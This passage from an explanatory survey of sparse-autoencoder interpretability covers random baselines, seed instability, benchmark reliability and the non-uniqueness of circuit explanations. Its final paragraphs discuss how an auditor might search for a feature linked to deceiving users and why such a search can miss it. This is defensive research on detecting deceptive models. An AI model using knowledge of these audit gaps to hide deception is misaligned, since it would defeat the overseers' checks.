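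On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, which measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where it fires. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding single features that track a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether one fact about a subject can be changed without changing others.

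This result depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, which is not entirely random. Training can still determine 36% of the squared length of a direction that has a similarity of 0.8 to its start. The strictly frozen versions explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for the trained SAE, and scored around 0.6 on causal editing. Learning does help, but much less than one would expect if high scores required the right features. By the 0.7 rule, every soft-frozen feature still counts as the random direction it started from. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

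Agreement between seeds is a harder test for random components to pass. Two SAEs with different frozen random directions would share almost no features. With 73,728 directions spread evenly in 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, a feature's closest match in another such dictionary would have a similarity of about 0.1. As a related control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Checking stability can therefore reveal some failures that interpretability scores miss.

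Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of them check whether removing a few features damages only the intended concept. At some settings, scores on both fell the longer an SAE trained, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse. Chanin also trained four variants of one type of SAE with three seeds each. On several measures, the best variant was different for every seed, so the result of a single comparison would mostly depend on the seed. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly separated the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other tests used 113 labeled data sets instead of five, which suggests that part of the problem is small tests.

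### Many explanations of one small network

SAEs describe the quantities inside a network, but mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, also tries to explain what the network computes with them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

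One network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then listed every way of assigning logical operations to a circuit's neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such assignments on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

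They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. They tested each candidate set of neurons by replacing its values with those from another input and checking that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Interventions helped with state-space models because each one had to reset whole coordinates of the hidden state, but here the researcher is free to choose which neurons count as a step, and many choices work.

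These counts overstate the number of truly different explanations, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both pass. The median number of explanations by the first method also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, which is somewhat reassuring because language models also perform many tasks. Nobody can list the explanations for a language model, so nobody knows whether the problem persists there. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to vanish at scale should show why.

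### Does it matter if the features are not unique?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses. Méloux and colleagues discuss the similar position that an explanation only needs to predict or control the network. They point out that physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions.

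The comparison with physics fits SAEs imperfectly. The two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but Li found that removing a feature and removing its match often have different effects. Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations but predict different effects from an intervention, as the four explanations of the mood diary did.

Usefulness is still a fair standard for some jobs because researchers can test it directly. Barez and colleagues suggest three checks for a feature: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. A feature that passes gives engineers a working control, even if another seed would have produced a different one. Such controls are not yet common. Jedryszek and Crook added features to a small model's activations while it wrote text,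 and a language model judged whether the text moved towards each feature's supposed concept. The text did so in 6.3% of cases with ordinary SAEs and in 13% with SAEs that used their penalty on weights.

A useful dictionary isn't enough for an auditor who wants to show that something is absent. If a search of 16,384 features finds none for deceiving users, the dictionary may have missed a rare feature, as most did in Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, or one trained with another seed might have found it. A claim to have found the mechanism behind a behavior has the same weakness. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, they can't both be right, and they call identifiability a "bare minimum" for such uses.

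Barez and colleagues recommend describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, reporting how stable they are across seeds, and looking for findings that hold across different types of SAE. They think supervised methods may be more reliable when an auditor already knows which concept to look for. For example, the auditor could collect honest and deceptive answers and train a classifier on the model's activations. The labels then serve as a response variable, but only for concepts that somebody thought to label.
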